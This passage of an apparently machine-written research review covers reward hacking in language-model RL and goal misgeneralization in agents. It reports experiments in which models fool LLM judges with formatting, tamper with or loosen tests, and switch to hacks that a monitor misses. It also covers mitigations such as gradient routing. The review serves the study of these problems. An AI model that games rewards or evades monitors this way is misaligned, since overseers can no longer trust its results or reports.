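$$2\,\big(s(K)-s(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

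where $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.1$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.025.

By this inequality, sharp differences in reward between similar answers prove that the reward is wrong, but a reward without them can still be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could therefore favor a flat maximum that is wrong, and could even cause reward hacking, though they did not see this in their experiments.

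The second step also assumes that the model's actions are continuous, with normally distributed noise around a mean, and that the flawed reward varies smoothly. But language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to define the distance between two answers. The assumption about the true reward is especially doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead of spelling, which helps only if that distance also suits the flawed reward and the model's errors.

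The update formula also shows a limit of the method. At an exact maximum of the flawed reward, $g$ is zero, so $g'$ is zero too and the update stops, however sharp or wrong the maximum is. The penalty can keep a model from climbing a steep path to a hack, but it gives no push away from a hack once training has fully converged there. (Gradients estimated from a few sampled answers are never exactly zero, so in practice some push may remain.)

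### A language model as the judge

The clearest test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using another 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, models learned to use unusual formatting that misled the judge. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems after training with the judge and after training with a simple program that checked the answer.

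| Training | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the larger model ended up far worse than it started. Gradient regularization prevented this more effectively than a KL penalty did. The smaller model's figures are averages over three seeds, but the larger model's come from single runs.

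The results with the checking program help distinguish a reduction in hacking from better training in general. For the smaller model, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 17 points with the judge and 12 points with the program, so most of its lead with the judge may have little to do with fooling a judge. For the larger model, it led by 12 points with the judge and 3 points with the program, which is better evidence of an effect on hacking.

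The gradient norm rose as hacking began, which fits the theory but doesn't show that the larger gradient caused the hacking. A model that has just found a new way to earn reward will have a large gradient whether or not it is hacking.

Gradient regularization had a smaller advantage over a KL penalty in training on human-style preferences. The 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization and 52.8% with a KL penalty. The differences were under 2 points for the two smaller models.

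Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. If each round of training reached its optimum, $i$ rounds would give the same result as a single penalty $i$ times weaker. In practice, no fixed penalty did as well. On a summarization task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, although they made no difference for one of the four models. The two procedures have the same optimum in theory, so the difference must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the flatter regions that the model reaches late in each round. Resets also need many more update steps, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

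### Keeping updates within trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that the direction of an update matters more than its steepness. Their method begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. A singular value decomposition of the resulting weight changes gives the $K$ strongest output directions for each weight matrix, which form the columns of $U$. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient matrix $G$ with

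$$G^{\parallel} = U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

where $\Lambda$ weights the directions by their share of the clean change. With $K=1$, every column of the update is a multiple of a single trusted direction, and everything else in the gradient disappears.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Under ordinary training, the flawed reward climbed to about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 and had fallen to zero after two passes through the data. With projection, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. With gradient regularization, it also fell to zero, though slightly later than under ordinary training.

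That failure matters for the flatness argument because a loophole in the prompt may keep earning reward however the model words its answer. The loophole would then be the kind of flat but wrong maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about. It is also possible that Deng and colleagues used a poor setting for a competing method.

Deng and colleagues call their work preliminary, and the protection may be temporary. Their batch settings imply about 95 steps per pass through the data, so the two-pass scores come from around step 190. The versions with five and ten directions stayed free of hacking until about step 200, and only the version with one direction stayed free of it for the full 400 steps. The projection also discards much of the gradient, so slower learning could explain some of the delay, though the true reward peaked at least as high as under ordinary training.

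The warm-up is a more serious confound because it gives the method information from trusted data that the other updates don't use. The natural control would be ordinary reinforcement learning after the same warm-up. Without it, we can't separate the effect of the projection from the effect of the trusted data.

Deng and colleagues also compared the main direction of weight change at steps 20 and 80. The similarity was around 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a hacking run. The lower similarity may only reflect that a model learns something new when it switches from solving problems to exploiting a loophole.

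### Storing the hack where it can be removed

The approaches described so far try to keep the model from hacking at all. Gradient routing lets it hack during training but tries to confine what it learns from hacking to weights that can be deleted afterwards. The largest test is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

One method freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new weights to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. A monitor flags some of the reward hacks. The flag determines only which weights are updated based on the answer, and the reward stays the same.

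| Source of the gradient | Effect on retain adapter | Effect on forget adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unflagged answer | × 1 | × 1 |
| Flagged answer | × 0 | × 2 |
| Answer in a separate "anchor" task | × 1 | none |

The anchor task is a similar task that offers no way to hack. The model does it with the forget adapter switched off, as the adapter will be after training. Here a sample's weight $w$ depends on which of the network's parameters are being updated, whereas in the template at the start of the report it was the same for all of them.

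The factor of 2 keeps the total pressure towards a flagged hack roughly the same as in ordinary training. Without it, flagged hacks would be reinforced less than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act like part of the reward. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, which would undo both factors, so Ward and colleagues estimate that size from the gradients before routing. They also leave flagged answers out of the GRPO baseline. Hacks tend to score highly, so including them would raise the baseline and make the unflagged answers fall below it on average.

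The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns a solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat in three broad ways, by tampering with the test, loosening the test's rules or changing the problem. The monitor caught every case of one kind of cheating and none of the others.

| Training | Answers that hack |
|---|---:|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| No intervention | most |
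| Lower reward for flagged answers | about 26% |
| No routing, forget adapter removed | about 22% |
| Gradient routing, forget adapter still present | up to 38% (flagged kind) |
| Gradient routing, forget adapter removed | 1.6% |
| Same, without the anchor task | 0.4% |

The reward penalty eliminated the kind of hack that the monitor could detect, but led the model to learn another kind that the monitor missed. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was not reward hacking.

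Removing one adapter was essential, because the model still hacked often while both were present. Removal without routing was not enough, since the version that updated both adapters on every answer still hacked 22% of the time after one was removed. The anchor task made no clear difference to hacking here. Training on the anchor task alone did not teach the model to hack either, but it improved puzzle-solving only slightly, whereas the routed model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when hacking was impossible. The anchor mattered more in smaller experiments, where performance on the intended task fell to near zero without it in two of six tasks.

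Gradient routing changes more than the update rule, because its monitor supplies information that the reward lacks. The comparison with the reward penalty largely controls for this, since both methods used the same monitor and only gradient routing used it to decide where learning happens. But Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the rate they chose for the reward penalty was three times as high. They also ran eight seeds with routing and only three for each baseline. The version without routing used the same learning rate as the full method, so the drop from 22% to 1.6% is safer evidence that routing matters.

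The experiments also used tasks in which reward penalties were known to backfire. When only half the puzzles allowed hacking, a much simpler method called inoculation prompting did equally well. It explicitly permits or requests the hack during training and drops that instruction afterwards.

### Why unflagged hacks disappeared too

Unflagged hacks still earn reward and update the retain adapter, so the final model could have learned them. The simplest explanation for why it didn't in the puzzle experiment is that the full model rarely explored them. It was already earning high reward from the flagged kind of hack, so the other kinds offered little extra. The retain adapter therefore had few examples of them to learn from.

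That can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the smaller tasks a 135-million-parameter model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training, and removing the forget adapter still suppressed them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter learns something that both kinds of hack share. Once that makes unflagged hacks likely, they may produce smaller updates in the rest of the model, or the forget adapter may absorb most of each update. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for either mechanism as limited.

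The outcome depends on which hacks the monitor catches. In one small addition task, swapping the flagged and unflagged kinds of hack left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. Random misses did less harm. Routing often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognize, presumably because the flagged hacks still resembled the rest.

Supervised training on fixed recordings removes exploration. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labeled a random fifth of those hacks. They then asked the model to hack on 99 new tasks. The model trained with routing never hacked, the one trained without routing hacked on about 80% of the tasks, and one trained only on honest sessions hacked on about 30%. Changing the update thus had a large effect on identical data, though each method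 was run with only one seed. Without the request to hack, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks honestly than the routed model did.

There is also some evidence that the forget adapter learned a broader tendency to cheat rather than a single trick. Ward and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained model on a hackable version of the programming task used as the anchor. The forget adapter had been switched off during anchor training, so it had never learned from that task. The model hacked 39.6% of the time with both adapters and 9.9% with the forget adapter removed, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Most of these hacks were of a kind that the puzzles didn't allow, so the adapter had learned more than one specific exploit. But the tendency was fragile, since in four of five versions of the prompt that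 looked less like the training puzzles, the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the starting model.

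## How much the rule matters beside data, architecture and random seed

Deliberate changes to the update, such as gradient routing, can have large effects, but the rule may matter little in ordinary training. One possible reason is that a network's architecture makes some ways of fitting the data far more common than others, so almost any method that fits the data would end up with one of the common ones. The rule would then make only small corrections to what the architecture and the data had already determined.

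### Networks found by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this view with a method that has no credit assignment. Their *guess and check* draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network labels every training image correctly. They used it to train LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to tell two classes of image apart. This network is flexible enough to fit the training images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks were about as accurate on test images as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues explain this with the *volume hypothesis*. They argue that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that don't, so even a random search will probably land on one.

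Guessing is practical only for tiny training sets, since coin flips would match 32 two-class labels about once in four billion tries. Chiang and colleagues used training sets of 2 to 32 images and compared guessed and trained networks only within groups with similar loss, measured after rescaling the weights. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they note that SGD does much better than guessing without this grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

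Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the original comparison had also put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and guessing 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD scored 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before. Large starting weights make the outputs large, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the labels are right. SGD then stops with some images only just on the correct side of the boundary. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which label such a network gives.

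Even so, 82.8% is far above the 50% expected by chance, so the architecture contributes a lot by itself. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) give evidence that the architecture is responsible. They could reproduce the guessing result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture built to lack the usual preference for simple functions.

The effects of network size differ between studies. Peleg and Hein found that widening the network helped SGD but not guessing, while adding layers hurt both about equally. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a much simpler model that multiplies several matrices together. They proved that guessing in this model gets worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number grows.

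Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied larger training sets by estimating how well a typical guessed network would do, without having to guess one. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table compares their estimates with full-batch gradient training for the smallest of their three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights.

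| Training images | Digits, guessed | Digits, trained | Clothing, guessed | Clothing, trained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of training shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 for the digits and from 27 points to 9 for the clothing. The other architectures mostly show the same trend. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more, and the optimizer less, as the data grow. That would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with work by Yang and others, who used more data and found support for the volume hypothesis.

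But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink anyway as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On digits, the guessed networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it is not clear that the optimizer stops mattering even within this range, and 600 images is still a very small training set.

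### Agreement on ordinary test images

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made a more detailed comparison, looking at which function a network learns and not just how accurate it is. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so with two possible labels there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions. For each function $f$ and training set $S$, they compared two probabilities:

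- $P_B(f\mid S)$, the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$, given that it fits $S$. This is the Bayesian posterior, and it is also how often guess and check would find $f$.
- $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, the probability that SGD, started from random weights, arrives at $f$.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues trained it up to a million times. They couldn't find weights that fit so many images by random guessing, so they estimated $P_B$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes infinitely wide random networks.

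The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total in each case. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random networks. The probabilities also agreed well for Adam and three other optimizers, and for convolutional and recurrent networks. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimizer causes only "second order" differences.

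An effect that is second-order in the sense of Mingard and colleagues could still decide which goal a network usually learns. Suppose only two functions are serious candidates, one that serves the intended goal and one that serves a proxy, and they are equally likely under random guessing. Changing the odds by a factor of ten in the proxy's favor would raise its probability from 50% to 91%, even though a factor of ten is tiny on a scale that covers 30 orders of magnitude.

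A bigger problem for applying this result to goals is that the test images came from the same source as the training images. In the digit-and-pixel task, a network that uses the shape and one that uses the pixel give the same labels on ordinary test images, so this method would count them as the same function. The close agreement between optimizers is therefore compatible with the differences Dragutinović and colleagues found between SGD and Muon on conflict images. Neither the guessing studies nor Mingard and colleagues tested conflict inputs.

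### How long a network remembers its starting weights

If training sampled from the networks that fit the data, details of the starting point should not matter much. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested the scale of the starting weights. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 after multiplying its random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. The network uses batch normalization, which largely cancels the scale of a layer's weights, so the multiplication hardly changes what the network computes before training, and any large effect must come from training.

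With a low learning rate and batches of 128, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale of starting weights, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest. Under the same settings, test accuracy varied across scales by 4.3 points for Adam and 4.0 for Muon. Training SGD for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

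A model with two weights and output $abx$ shows why longer training doesn't help. Gradient descent in very small steps changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ by equal amounts, so any initial difference between them remains, however well the model fits. An L2 penalty shrinks this difference exponentially. Adam also changes it because it rescales the two gradients separately, and larger or noisier SGD steps change it more slowly.

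SGD can also forget. With a standard recipe (a learning rate 100 times higher, momentum, weight decay and augmented images), its spread fell to zero and its accuracy rose to 94.2%. Das and colleagues therefore attribute forgetting to the whole recipe rather than to the choice of optimizer alone. They studied one family of networks on one dataset and varied only the scale of the starting weights.

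We can't rank the rule against the starting weights in general, because the rule partly determines how much the starting weights matter. If we compared Adam with low-rate SGD, we might find that initialization has a large effect under one and hardly any under the other.

### Training situations that change the goal

Most of the direct evidence on what changes an agent's goal concerns the training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

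An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate overstates how well it has learned to pursue the coin. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental hits by counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

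A small change in the training data largely corrected the goal the agents learned, with no change to the learning algorithm, PPO. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went past it much less often, and placing it at random in a larger share of levels reduced this further.

Other tasks need more varied training data. In Langosco and colleagues' original maze task, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they varied its position within a region around that corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent is still rewarded for heading to the corner when the cheese is near it, whereas an agent that ignores a coin in the middle of a level is penalized.

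Shah and colleagues corrected an agent's goal by lengthening the training episodes. The agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. When agents trained on these episodes played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not, and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

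Longer episodes also let credit reach further back, so this experiment changed part of the credit assignment rule as well. The data are still the better explanation, because an apple gives its reward immediately and an agent doesn't need long-range credit to learn its value. The agent does need to experience a world without monsters to learn that shields are useless there.

### Searching for the levels that separate two goals

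To measure how much of this distinguishing data an agent needs, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small worlds and varied the share of levels in which the proxy goal and the true goal require different behavior. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless such levels made up at least about 10% of the total in two worlds and about 1% in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed the training objective from maximizing average return over a fixed mix of levels to minimizing regret under the worst possible mix, which is called *minimax regret* training. The *regret* of a policy in a level is how much less it earns there than the best possible policy. They prove that this training rules out goal misgeneralization in theory. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax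 regret optimum has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment.

In practice, an adversary stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary shows it more of these levels. When the cheese was in the corner in 99% of the original levels, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents, while all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking ones.

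All of these methods trained the same kind of network with PPO, so the backward pass and the policy update were the same, and the improvement came from the choice of levels. That improvement depended on finding the right levels. When those levels were rare enough, every method failed in some world except the most advanced one, which had access to the true regret. One method with a poor estimate of regret did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests.

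Changing the reward can also help. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, interrupted training in the maze after two-thirds of the steps and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of the agent's routes in mazes with the cheese in random places. They trained a reward model on its preferences and used it for the rest of training, in the original mazes. They tested ten sizes for the region around the corner where the cheese was placed during training, and generalization improved for seven of them. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner. In those mazes every route to the cheese is also a route to the corner, so even a reward model that distinguishes the two goals cannot favor one over the other.

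### Different goals from different seeds

When the training data fit two goals equally well, chance can determine which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, matching color over shape. This kind of network does not have a fixed preference for color, though the result could suggest one.

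In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the task and observed more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to find the object through one color channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed and retraining could alter an agent's preferences. Some agents behaved quite differently from the rest.

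This does not contradict the idea that training resembles random sampling. If two goals take up similar amounts of weight space, random sampling would also produce some agents with each. A change in the proportion of seeds that lead to each goal would show an effect of the credit assignment rule.

Detecting such a change takes many runs. Suppose 50% of agents learn to follow color under one rule and 70% under another. An experimenter would need about 93 agents per rule to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With ten seeds per rule, which is more than is usual in this literature, the experimenter could detect only a very large effect.

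### Does enough training make the path irrelevant?

A theoretical disagreement underlies these experiments. One side expects training to converge on whatever earns the most reward. On this view, a policy that earns less always leaves room for improvement, so a strong enough optimizer should eventually remove it, and the details of the update affect only how long this takes. Demski makes this kind of argument when he replies to his critics that manipulators should eventually lose if training penalizes manipulation.

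Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, takes the other side in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that were active when it arrived, and does not by itself give an agent the goal of getting reward. On this view, the agent's eventual goals depend on which computations happened to be active early on, and an action that would earn high reward has no influence if the agent never tries it. The policy-gradient formula supports the last point, since its sum includes only actions the agent took.

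A small example shows where each side is right. Suppose an agent chooses between honest work, which earns 1, and a hack, which earns 2. Let $p$ be the probability of the hack, and let a single weight set its log-odds. The average policy-gradient update then gives

$$\dot p = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

This is always positive, so the agent does converge on the hack. But if $p$ starts at 1%, reaching 50% takes about 108 units of time, and if it starts at 0.01%, it takes about 10,000. A variant called the natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly the weight affects the probabilities, gives

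$$\dot p = p\,(1-p),$$

and the times are only 4.6 and 9.2. Both rules have the same endpoint. If training stops at time 1,000, though, an agent that starts at 0.01% will have learned the hack under the second rule and will still be working honestly under the first.

When both actions earn the same reward, the average return doesn't depend on $p$, and both equations become $\dot p = 0$. The convergence argument then can't be used to predict which action the agent will favor. The agent keeps its initial odds unless something other than the reward changes them, such as the clipping and normalization terms in GRPO or a feature that the two actions share.

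Most cases of goal misgeneralization fall between these extremes, because a few training levels distinguish the goals. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of the levels distinguishes the goals, and the agent's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Regret is never negative, so the average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, this bound is 0.1, so the agent must pursue the true goal fairly well. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the bound is 1, which any policy satisfies. This agrees with the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues on rare distinguishing levels. The convergence argument therefore constrains the agent's goal only when the share of distinguishing levels is large compared with the remaining regret.

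More varied training levels can't always determine which goal an agent learns. An agent that does the task and an agent that does whatever earns reward behave identically wherever the reward is accurate. They behave differently only where the reward is flawed, and there the second agent earns more reward.

Turner's argument makes it plausible that the rule matters, but it doesn't show how much. The goals a network acquires could depend heavily on the path of training, while that path depends mainly on the seed or the order of the data. The architecture could also make simple proxies such as "move right" so much easier to learn that networks learn them first under every rule. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or are rewarded more often, and neither property is specific to one optimizer.

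### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to change only the optimizer or the backward pass and then measure goal misgeneralization in agents. The nearest evidence comes from two studies. Zhang and Liu changed only the optimizer and used conflict inputs, but their networks were classifiers. Langlois and Everitt changed the update rule and measured what agents pursued, but the rules produced different results because something altered the agents' actions, not because the training levels were ambiguous.

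Langosco and colleagues found two different proxies within a single agent trained on CoinRun. PPO uses the same experience to train an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the return. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a location. The same data and rewards can thus produce two proxies, depending on how training uses them. But the actor and critic also perform different tasks, so the update is not the only difference between them.

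CoinRun would suit a direct test because the optimizer's effect could be compared with that of changing the share of levels with randomly placed coins. An experimenter could train agents with Adam, Muon and SGD at several shares between 0 and 2%, check that they all finish ordinary levels equally well, and find the share at which each optimizer's agents start to go for the coin. If one optimizer needed 0.5% and another 1%, switching from the second to the first would have about the same effect as doubling the share. At 0%, where the coin is always at the end of the level, the experiment would also show whether the optimizer changes the proportion of seeds whose agents ignore the coin.
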